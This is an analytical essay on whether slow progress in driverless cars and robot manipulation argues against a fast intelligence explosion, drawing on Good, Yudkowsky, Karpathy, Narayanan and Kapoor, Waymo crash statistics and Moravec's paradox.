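# What slow progress in driving and robotics says about an intelligence explosion

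## The intelligence explosion and the argument from slow domains

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI that improves AI makes progress much faster than human researchers did. The idea dates from the 1960s. People who work on AI disagree about whether such a period is coming and how quickly it would unfold. Skeptics often point to self-driving cars and dexterous robots, which engineers demonstrated decades before anyone could rely on either. They infer that competence in the real world comes slowly and would hold an explosion back. Their opponents answer that AI could improve itself entirely inside computers, or that slow periods in AI tend to end suddenly.

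### Good's argument and the loops inside it

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the original argument in a 1965 paper. Suppose a machine can far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He also thought someone would probably build one within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). That forecast was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on the date.

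Good imagined a machine that excels at everything, but his argument requires only that it excel at designing AI. Such a machine would start the same loop even if it were hopeless at everything else. Much of the later dispute about cars depends on this distinction between general ability and skill at designing AI.

Good also assumed that each round of improvement would be large enough to produce the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made that assumption the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He used the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show how much can depend on a small difference. The reaction died away if each neutron led on average to fewer than one new neutron, but at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky sorted opinions about self-improving AI similarly: a "fizzle" if the returns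 are below one, a "combustion" if they are just above one and AI only speeds up ordinary economic growth, and an explosion if they are well above one.

There is a further gap between designing a machine and having one. A design for better software is very nearly the software, while a design for a better chip still needs a factory. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, therefore separates three feedback loops:

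- Software: AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce the next AI, with a delay of about three months to train each new model.
- Chip technology: AI designs better chips, which then run better AI, with a delay of many months.
- Chip production: AI and robots build more chip factories and so more chips, with a delay of years.

Robots that build more robots would form a separate loop, and the rapid growth in physical production that could follow is called an industrial explosion. A software intelligence explosion would use only the first loop in the list, with the world's stock of chips roughly fixed. Forethought expects software to come first and chip production last, partly because robotics has been a relatively slow area of AI.

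Chips matter because they supply compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. If a laboratory doubles its research staff without buying more chips, its compute stays the same and the new staff will have to wait to use it.

### The skeptics' argument

Writers who cite cars and robots against an explosion seldom set the argument out in steps. In steps, it goes like this:

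1. AI stalled for years in driving and robotics.
2. It stalled because competence in the real world requires slow contact with the world.
3. AI research, or something else that an explosion must pass through, requires the same slow contact.
4. So an intelligence explosion will be slow.

A stall here is a period of years in which AI in some domain stays below skilled human performance despite serious effort. Self-driving would be in a stall if, after ten more years of work, cars that manage most journeys still needed a person ready to take the wheel. *Self driving car bets*, an essay on what its author learned from betting on the technology, attributes the difficulty to the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", which is much wider than one would expect from benchmark scores.

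The premise about stalls concerns capability, meaning what a system can do under test. Deployment, meaning how widely people use the system, often lags behind capability. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures reflect people's habits at least as much as the models' limits. Similarly, a city may lack driverless cars because the cars cannot cope with its streets or because a regulator has not approved them, and only the first reason would count as a stall.

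Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give the best-known account of why contact with the world is slow. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the source of the usage figures above, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which produced better cars. AlphaZero's process took hours, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever errors have serious consequences and no good simulator exists. They add that much of what organizations know is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it sector by sector, or even firm by firm.

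Little of this concerns AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case for slow impact holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". They think a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a sudden moment of self-improvement, but they allow that AI might speed up the invention of methods without limit. Anyone who uses their comparison to argue against a fast software loop needs other support for the third premise.

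Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argued in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (Transformer, 2026) that AI research is itself a set of skills people learn on the job, such as judging which experiments are worth running or keeping an enormous computing cluster working. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done yet. Reed suspects that even a determined effort to record it would need months of data before training could begin, and that the first attempt would fail.

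*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reaches the premise by a different argument, which it calls the "Embodied Bottleneck". If AI must form new concepts to go far beyond human ability, it must also check those concepts against physical reality, and chemical reactions do not run faster because the chemist thinks faster. Self-improvement might then proceed at the pace of laboratory science. Genewein and colleagues present this as a possibility and treat its importance as an open research question. Their point about hardware is less speculative. Manufacturing better chips involves physical work that nobody can speed up at will, which delays any self-improvement that depends on new chips.

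### Two replies

Some reply that software need not get through physical domains first, which denies the third premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, from *Situational Awareness* (2024): "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." He describes a researcher's job as reading papers, thinking of ideas, writing code to test them, interpreting the results and starting again, all of which happens on a computer. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2013, when he imagined an AI that reinvests its gains "without the need to build new chip factories first".

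Someone who makes this argument can accept everything the skeptics believe about cars. Progress in driving was slow because roads are dangerous places to learn, and AI research does not happen on roads. The argument also allows for delays in research. Aschenbrenner regards limited compute as the most important constraint, since a million automated researchers would still share one stock of chips. He also grants that the last tenth of the job may be hard to automate, which he guesses would add a couple of years. But he denies that AI research faces the constraint that held back cars. Reed's objection about unwritten skills therefore needs a separate answer, because a job can be entirely virtual and still take years of practice to learn.

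The reply that stalls end abruptly can accept all three premises and dispute only whether the conclusion follows from them. A domain may progress slowly for twenty years and quickly in the twenty-first, so a long stall can be a poor guide to what comes next. The standard example is the board game Go. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a long debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern on Go's history. Programs that relied on searching through possible moves were improving little before DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with neural networks, and years later programs of the older kind still did not approach human champions. Gwern describes progress in general as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each method improves and then levels off, and a forecaster who looks only at the level stretch will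 miss the next rise.

Christiano answered that jumps like AlphaGo occur where few people are trying. Once a field attracts a lot of money, many teams fill in the intermediate steps and progress looks smooth. By that reasoning, driving, which absorbed many billions of dollars, would be a better guide than Go to AI research, which is now heavily funded too. Yudkowsky offered other analogies, such as the Wright brothers, who built the first plane that could fly at all rather than enlarging one that almost worked. Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", a fair complaint because either side can keep producing examples.

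Even if fully granted, the point about abrupt endings removes a reason to expect slow progress but gives no reason to expect fast progress, because a stall that will end suddenly may still last another twenty years. It does raise a difficult question about the second premise. If a new method ends a stall without any extra contact with the world, then the stall was due to the lack of that method. Go can't settle whether this is true of driving, because a Go program can play itself as often as its makers like and so never lacked practice.

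### Four separate claims

People who say that an intelligence explosion will be "slow" may mean that it will start late, run slowly once started, cover few skills, or take a long time to change the physical world. These are separate claims. Someone could consistently expect AI research to speed up tenfold within a year and factories to change little for fifteen years. A stall in driving or robotics may therefore be good evidence for one claim and no evidence for another.

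The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the most direct argument from cars about when an intelligence explosion could start. He reasons that human-level AI ought to be able to drive, so if driving is decades away, human-level AI is at least as far away. This assumes that an explosion has to wait for a machine that can do everything a person can. If a machine that can do AI research is enough, the argument fails, and the place to look for early signs is research work.

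One measure of such work is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. AXRP's episode *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, used the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. These figures are for software and research tasks. Because progress may not be the same across different kinds of tasks, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving and operating a computer.

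The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on returns to research and on delays. Some proponents assume very fast growth. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) describes a model by Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth could last, because ideas get harder to find. For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. This objection would be serious even without the record of driving and robotics. Slow progress in those domains is evidence about the speed of an explosion only if the self-improvement loop contains a similarly slow step.

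Driving is better evidence about how many skills an explosion would cover, because that dispute is about transfer, or whether skill in one domain carries over to another. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI becomes good at what it has the chance to practice. Code is the programmer's actual work, whereas most writing about other jobs only describes them, so an AI that has mastered AI research may remain a novice at running a company. Progress inside the laboratory could still be very rapid. Tom Davidson of Forethought instead expects that automated researchers would soon find a learning method that can pick up most skills from little data. He can also cite driving, since a teenager learns it in about 20 hours of practice.

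The two camps agree most about the physical world. Transformer reports that both mostly expect delays there even after fully general AI exists, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees, since finding out which medicines slow aging might mean waiting 60 years for the patients to age. The camps still disagree about how long most other changes would take. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, and point out that the productivity gains from electricity took nearly forty years to appear after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and how they worked. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent AI would soon solve robotics and that an industrial explosion would follow within years. Slow progress in robotics is direct evidence against that forecast, whatever it implies about software.

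## Driverless cars as the skeptics' main example

### The record from 1986 to 2026

In 1986 engineers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a truck that drove itself on roads. A year later the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that his vehicle had driven itself along an autobahn outside Munich at 90 kilometers an hour. Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), recalls hearing the announcement and calls the demonstration monumental. For decades, neither vehicle led to anything the public could use. Google began its own project in 2009, and in about 2014 one of its cars drove Andrej Karpathy around Palo Alto without a mistake. Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that the ride had made him think the technology was very close.

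Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. In February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and by the end of October it operated in 15 American cities, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

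Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026, according to the count it publishes with its crash data. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, put the total above 300 million by late October. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about three where human drivers would have had 58.

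Waymo has a stake in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found similar ones. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For all crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, the reduction was 68%. The reduction was larger in Phoenix (76%) than in San Francisco (35%), and in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its cars crashed 4% more often than people.

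Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's rivals, because companies in the United States must report crashes but not mileage, which only Waymo volunteers. After cleaning the federal data for 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise (then owned by General Motors) and 10 for Amazon's Zoox. Without mileage, those counts don't show which company's cars were safest.

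Waymo's cars also work within limits. They drive on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and in 2026 Waymo kept them off freeways for more than two months. In California, remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per hundred rides (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Karpathy suspected in 2025 that driverless services had mostly moved the driver out of sight rather than removed him, though he added that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Four assists per hundred rides is too few for remote staff to be doing most of the driving, but enough that Waymo still needs them.

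### How much of the delay was the technology

Until about 2019, driverless cars weren't good enough, so more permissive regulators would have made little difference. Brooks wrote that year that every experimental deployment on public roads worldwide still had a human on board to take over. Uber aimed for its safety drivers to intervene only once every 13 miles, and its cars fell well short of that.

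The causes are harder to separate after 2020. Waymo had a working service in Phoenix, yet four years later it had reached only three more cities. Karpathy's explanation was that the company ran few cars because each one, with its sensors, maintenance and support staff, cost more than it earned. The accounts fit that explanation. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and some smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Nearly half the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter were without a passenger.

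Regulation also mattered, at least in California. The state's utilities commission approved a large expansion in August 2026, and Waymo's next filing covered 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796. The company still said it would expand gradually, perhaps out of caution or because it was short of cars. Paul Christiano, who lost money betting on the technology, thought the pandemic had also been a major setback for ride-hailing.

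This evidence suggests that driverless cars were delayed before 2020 mostly because they couldn't drive well enough, and spread slowly afterwards mostly because of cost and caution. The division is rough because caution and capability overlap. A company will hold back a car if it is unsure the car is safe, and it has good reason to be unsure until the car has driven a long way.

The length of the stall also depends on where one starts counting. Thirty-four years passed between the Carnegie Mellon truck and the Phoenix service, but for much of that time the field consisted of small research groups. Counting only the years of serious effort, the stall ran from roughly 2009 to the early 2020s. Karpathy would object that it hasn't ended, since by self-driving he means a world in which people no longer need a license. No car can yet drive anywhere in any conditions, which engineers call Level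 5. Waymo's cars are Level 4, meaning they can drive without human supervision only under certain conditions. Under those conditions, they outperform the average human driver.

### What people in the field expected

Skeptics often add that the people building the cars were wildly overconfident, and that AI companies' predictions should be treated with the same skepticism today. Their usual example is Elon Musk, who predicted in 2015 that Teslas would have complete autonomy by 2017, and in 2019 that a million Teslas would be on the road the next year that could drive themselves without anyone needing to pay attention. Brooks publicly predicted that there would be no truly autonomous Tesla taxis at the end of 2020, and he was right.

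In early 2016, Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He later made about a dozen similar bets, because almost everyone he spoke to thought he was too optimistic. The three people he asked who worked on self-driving cars thought even odds were crazy. He attributed the optimism about self-driving cars to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. Valuations are weak evidence of overconfidence, since an investor can sensibly back a technology with a modest chance of an enormous payoff.

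Christiano's account relies on only three acquaintances, and some engineers were optimistic. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a driver's license. Still, the account weakens the claim that specialists in general were too optimistic.

In 2016 he had put the chance at 60%. He later decided that 30% to 40% would have been reasonable on the same evidence, and that 10% would have been about as bad a forecast as 60%. In mid-2023 he guessed that driverless cars would take another two and a half years to reach ten of the country's fifty largest cities, or until about the start of 2026. Waymo was in six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 15 cities by October, so his guess was off by months.

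The history of driverless cars is a complicated guide to whom to trust about AI. In 2023 Christiano gave a 30% chance to transformative AI by July 2033, meaning AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts would have. The AI specialists he most respected thought that estimate too low, whereas driving specialists had thought his estimate for cars too high. Someone who learned from cars to believe specialists over outsiders should therefore have become more optimistic about AI. AI researchers may have more reason to talk up their field than self-driving engineers had, but the record of driving doesn't establish that difference in incentives.

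### Driving as a lower bound on general intelligence

Brooks drew the boldest conclusion from the delay. He argued that human-level AI cannot arrive before driverless cars do, since any human-level AI could drive. He took his date for driverless cars from Urmson, by then head of the startup Aurora, who had spoken of "30 to 50 years". That put human-level AI no earlier than about 2049, roughly the date given in the more optimistic surveys of the time. Brooks thought this was a very low bound. He had answered 2200 in a survey of AI experts, and later wished he had said 2300.

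The logic is valid, but Brooks uses Urmson's forecast of how long driverless cars would take to spread as a bound on their capability. One of Brooks's readers quoted interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a gradual phase-in over the next 30 to 50. Brooks answered that those early services would operate only in restricted areas and would not be Level 5. He was correct, and Waymo's service still isn't Level 5. But the time it takes to replace most of a country's cars depends on factories, prices and laws as well as on what the software can do.

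His inequality is also compatible with general AI arriving soon, because it requires only that driving be solved no later than general AI. If researchers built a general machine in 2030, it could learn to drive that same year. Forecasts of a long wait for Level 5 would then be wrong because they assumed that engineers would keep working on cars in the ordinary way. The argument supports a late date for general AI only if one already believes that general AI won't be what solves driving.

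The argument does provide a fair test of any claim to human-level AI, since a system at that level should be able to learn to drive wherever a person can. It is less useful for predicting when a machine could do AI research because, as Christiano points out, nobody knows whether driving is the easier of the two. Evolution made people excellent at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving may feel easy to us and still be as hard for a machine as engineering or science. In that case, machines could do research before they can drive.

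### The march of nines

Karpathy's argument is about reliability. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. He holds that each further nine takes as much work as the one before, and calls the process a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is therefore only the first of several stages that take equal work. He estimates that the team at Tesla got through two or three nines during his five years there.

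That is about two years per nine. Going from 90% to 99.999% means adding four nines, so at Tesla's pace it would take about eight years. The estimate moves a good deal with Karpathy's uncertainty about how many nines his team gained:

| Nines gained in five years | Years per nine | Time for the failure rate to halve | Years from 90% to 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 9 months | 10 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 7 months | 8 |
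| 3 | 1.7 | 6 months | 6.7 |

The result is consistent with what happened. Karpathy had his faultless ride in about 2014, and Waymo opened in San Francisco about eight years later, in 2022. The match is weak evidence, though, because the rate comes from a different company and a single good ride can't show that a car works even 90% of the time.

The march of nines is exponential improvement if each nine takes the same effort, even though the work is a slog for engineers. If failures become ten times rarer every two years, they become half as common about every seven months. The same curve appears in METR's work on time horizons. Suppose an AI has a constant chance *h* of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of *L* minutes is then *e*<sup>−*hL*</sup>, which equals one half when *L* = ln 2 / *h*. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles this task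 length, which is the time horizon. Under this assumption, METR's seven-month doubling on software tasks means that failure rates are falling at almost exactly Karpathy's pace, although METR measured slower progress for Tesla's driving software.

Karpathy and the people who expect rapid progress disagree about how fast a system moves along the curve and how many nines of reliability it needs before it is useful, but they may agree about the curve's shape.

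If each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, it takes the same amount of time only when effort stays constant from year to year. If a team of fixed size needs eight years to add four nines, the same team would finish in just under four years if its effective effort doubled every two years. In an intelligence explosion, effort would grow much faster than that because AI would supply the labor. Karpathy may still be right about today's systems, since AI must be reliable enough to do useful work before effort can grow that way. But we can't infer the pace of an intelligence explosion from Tesla's pace with human engineers.

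The number of nines of reliability needed depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo has about six nines when measured by injury crashes per mile, but fewer than two when measured by rides completed without remote help, because remote staff step in about four times per hundred rides. Waymo can run a business with that much remote help because a car that can't handle a situation can usually stop and request assistance. A system that can detect when it is stuck and wait for help needs far fewer nines than one whose every error does damage.

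### Whether software needs as many nines

Karpathy extends the argument to programming. A hobbyist who lets an AI write a small program can tolerate a bug, but a bug in software that companies and their customers rely on might expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He thinks the potential harm is almost unbounded and that careful software work resembles driving in this respect. In 2025, he expected that AI agents would need about a decade to become capable of doing the work of an employee or intern.

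Patel pressed Karpathy on the comparison, beginning with the consequences of failure. He said human drivers make one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without a mistake. (An ordinary American driver would take closer to thirty years to cover that distance.) But Patel also saw merit in Karpathy's reply. An AI writes large amounts of code continuously, so it could produce seven years' worth of human output, and make its one catastrophic mistake, in far less than seven years.

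Christiano's answer to the same comparison seems stronger. Driving is an unusual job even for people, because most minutes are easy but the driver must not go wrong in the few that aren't. A programmer has time to think and can test the result before anyone depends on it, whereas a car can't take a corner again to see whether the first attempt was a mistake. Testing makes it easy to add nines of reliability. If an AI writes faulty code one time in a hundred and its tests catch nine faults out of ten, only one piece of code in a thousand is released with a fault, which raises its reliability from 99% to 99.9%.

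The calculation works only if the tests catch the faults that matter. Code can pass every test and still have a security hole that nobody thought to test for, which is the kind of failure Karpathy had in mind. His argument is therefore strongest for banks, hospitals and public databases. It is less convincing for AI research, where most experimental code runs inside the laboratory and a bad experiment usually wastes some compute and a few days. Large training runs are an exception, since a hidden bug could waste weeks on an expensive cluster.

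Patel's next objection was that much of the time spent on cars went into problems that AI developers no longer have to solve. Engineers had to build systems with reliable vision and enough common sense to cope with, say, a person waving traffic down the road. Large models trained on text and images now come with a good deal of both. Putting such a model into a new line of work might be like taking an existing driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed only in part. He said the models have more general ability than a car's software, but they are still fallible and nobody knows exactly how much they can do without further work.

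Waymo's expansion offers some support for Patel here. It took eleven years from the start of Google's project to the first public service, then two years to the next city, and in 2026 the company went from six metropolitan areas to 15 cities in about eight months. Later cities evidently took much less work than the first. But the expansion doesn't show whether AI could move from programming to accountancy as easily as Waymo moved from Phoenix to Atlanta, because streets in different American cities have far more in common than most pairs of jobs.

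Karpathy mostly accepted two further differences. A car must react at once using its onboard computer, which limits the size of its model, whereas an AI doing office work can usually take longer and run on bigger machines. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, but said that serving huge numbers of users would bring back some pressure for speed. Patel also pointed out that each additional driverless taxi requires another car, while another copy of a trained model costs little to run. Karpathy readily agreed. He said that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, and that he expected much faster adoption where only bits are involved.

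This concession matters a lot for how quickly AI could speed up AI research, because that work is mostly digital. Karpathy kept the rest of the analogy. He expects AI in other fields to face its own versions of the remote operators, the insurance questions and the protesters who disable robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them. Those obstacles mainly affect how widely people use a technology, so a laboratory that uses its own AI on its own research will meet few of them.

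In early 2026 Karpathy wrote that coding agents had begun to work, and in May he joined Anthropic to use its model Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Both steps are consistent with the march of nines. In the interview he had already said he used coding agents every day and expected them to keep improving, and an agent that has begun to work may still be several nines short of the reliability a bank would need to let it handle customer records unsupervised. His new job suggests that AI can be worth using for research well before it is that reliable, at least if researchers check its work.

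### Deployment as a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor put the bottleneck in the feedback loop between use and improvement that their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute found in driving. Narayanan, in slides for the World Bank, divides the path of a technology into four stages and illustrates them with AI for programming:

- Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model.
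- Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in.
- Early adoption begins when individuals use the product, for instance to make simple apps.
- Adaptation comes when people and institutions change how they work to suit the technology.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and the later stages feed back into the earlier ones. Narayanan argues in his slides that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. If so, companies can't perfect a product in private before releasing it.

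Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), applies this to self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow impact doesn't depend on slow progress in AI methods, so they say that people should not adopt their view because a new model is disappointing, or abandon it because one is impressive. They doubt that AI improving its own design would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie partly outside the systems. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm the delay does, and a better algorithm would not fix that.

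The driving record supports the feedback loop, and simple statistics explain why the loop is slow. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in *N* trials, a tester needs about 3*N* trials in a row without one. Showing 99.999% reliability takes some 300,000 faultless trials, and each additional nine takes ten times as many. Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates have a crash that kills or seriously injures someone about once every five million miles. A company would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its cars do better. It needs cars on the road to collect those miles but shouldn't deploy many until it has them, so the fleet has to grow in steps.

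Waymo's total driverless mileage grew from about 50 million miles at the end of 2024 to 271 million in June 2026, a rate that would multiply the total by ten every two years or so. A company would need that rate of growth to confirm one more nine of reliability every two years. By this measure, Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limit and Karpathy's march of nines are closely related, since wider deployment provides the evidence for each new nine.

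Tesla is an awkward case for the skeptics. In 2019, as one of Brooks's readers pointed out, it already had more than half a million cars on the road collecting data. Waymo had a tiny fleet by comparison, yet it was running a driverless service the next year. Karpathy attributes Waymo's early start to the number of sensors on its cars, and he expects Tesla's cheaper approach to spread further eventually. Data from use was necessary, but how useful each mile was depended in good part on equipment and methods. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that companies learn less from miles driven with a human supervising than from miles driven without one.

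How far the speed limit applies to AI research depends on what a laboratory has to wait for. A self-driving company has to wait for its cars to drive enough miles, but a laboratory testing whether its coding agent is reliable can run 300,000 trials on parallel copies, provided it has the compute and a way to score the answers. Computers may not be able to score some skills, and Narayanan has debated with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra how much an AI could learn inside a data center alone. But a laboratory can also invent a method, build it into a product and have its own researchers adopt it within weeks, before any outside customer has to change how they work.

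## Robot hands and Moravec's paradox

The danger of crashes held back driverless cars, but it doesn't explain why robot hands are still clumsy. A robot that drops a plate in a laboratory endangers nobody, and no regulator has to approve the attempt, so something besides safety must also make physical skills slow to learn. The usual explanation is Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning is easy for machines and hard for people, while perception and movement are the reverse.

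### Moravec's explanation and Erdil's forecast

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the pattern in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could already match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, but engineers could hardly give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for up to a billion years, and natural selection has built that experience into large parts of the brain, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec thought that people see and move so well that they don't notice how hard it is, and that reasoning feels hard only because we are new to it. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", in a passage that Narayanan quotes and disputes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), an essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

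Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, turned this explanation into a forecast in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He estimates that the brain performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, about as many as a single high-end AI chip. A 30-year-old has lived for roughly a billion seconds, so their brain has used 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations to learn everything it knows. The leading AI models had already used at least that much computation in training, and far more data than any person takes in. If they had learned as efficiently as brains do, they would have outperformed people at everything. They didn't, so the brain must have better learning methods for at least some tasks.

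Erdil then asks which tasks those are. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, or about 100 terabytes at one byte each. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so it can't contain what an adult knows. Evolution could design only the brain's layout, its rules for learning and some basic instincts. It should have done this best for skills that are very old and that helped animals leave more descendants. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but reasoning is too new. Communication is old, but being good at it did little for an animal while the rest of its species was bad at it. Machines should therefore catch up soonest on tasks where evolution did least, and where they can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

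Erdil adds a rule of thumb for spotting such tasks. People are nearly equal in traits that evolution strongly selected for. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbor's, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. A wide gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, suggests that machines will master the task early. One reader of Erdil's essay objected that Olympic gymnasts also far outperform ordinary people. Another replied that walking and running are better examples of what evolution selected for. Someone who walks a marathon takes about nine hours, only 4.5 times as long as the fastest runner, whereas 4.5 times as much thinking time would rarely keep an ordinary player from losing to a chess champion. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves a lot of room to decide afterwards which activities count as evolutionarily old.

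Erdil therefore expected the abstract parts of mathematics and science, "including AI research", to be among the earlier tasks that machines take over, along with software engineering, writing, digital art and much of what senior managers do remotely. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. The only obstacle he saw to automating research was a shortage of good training data, and he thought developers could overcome it by paying people to produce more data or by generating it with AI.

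Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, estimated how soon developers might find learning methods as good as the brain's. Evolution found them with at most 10<sup>45</sup> operations, a limit he takes from thermodynamics. AI developers had so far used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup>, and he expected that total to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. He assumed that the right method was equally likely to turn up at any order of magnitude in between, so covering three of the remaining 15 to 19 gave a chance of 16% to 20%. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argued that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for worse methods with more computation. The assumption of equal likelihood mostly reflects ignorance, so the estimate deserves little weight.

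His warning about robots is more useful. In 2025, robots would have scored so low on any good test that a straight line through their scores might not reach human level for decades or even centuries, but such extrapolations have repeatedly failed in AI.

The evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox gives little support to skeptics who cite robot hands as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Erdil agrees with them that robotics is hard, but he infers from the same premises that AI research is comparatively easy to automate.

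### What robots can do with their hands

Most industrial robots still follow a script or a remote operator, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for Epoch AI. An arm in a car factory, for example, welds the same joint thousands of times. Robots that learn are newer. *Can robotics take off like GenAI* (Lambert, 2023) traces Google's work from QT-Opt in 2018, which trained arms to handle objects by trial and error using camera images, to robots that followed instructions in ordinary language by 2022. Meanwhile, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. These systems worked best in the surroundings they had trained in. Lambert thought moving a robot to a new environment was far harder than switching a chatbot to a new language, and he expected "slow burns like autonomous vehicles".

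In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, which it made by training a model that already understood text and images to produce robot movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls this the field's "GPT-3 moment", after the 2020 language model that first handled a wide range of tasks without separate training for each. RT-2 was an early robot foundation model, meaning one that developers train broadly and then adapt to particular jobs.

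The table gives some of the strongest measured results since then. They come from Rivière and Denain's survey; *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics startup Physical Intelligence; and *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026), a Chinese report on another startup, Generalist.

| Developer | Task | Success rate | Trials | New places or objects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA Robotics | Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | Over 850 | Not stated for this run |
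| Generalist | Several simple tasks | 99% on average | Not given | Not stated |
| Figure | Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | 95% | One unedited hour | No |
| Physical Intelligence | Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Not given | Not stated for this figure |
| ByteDance | Threading shoelaces | 83% | Not given | No |
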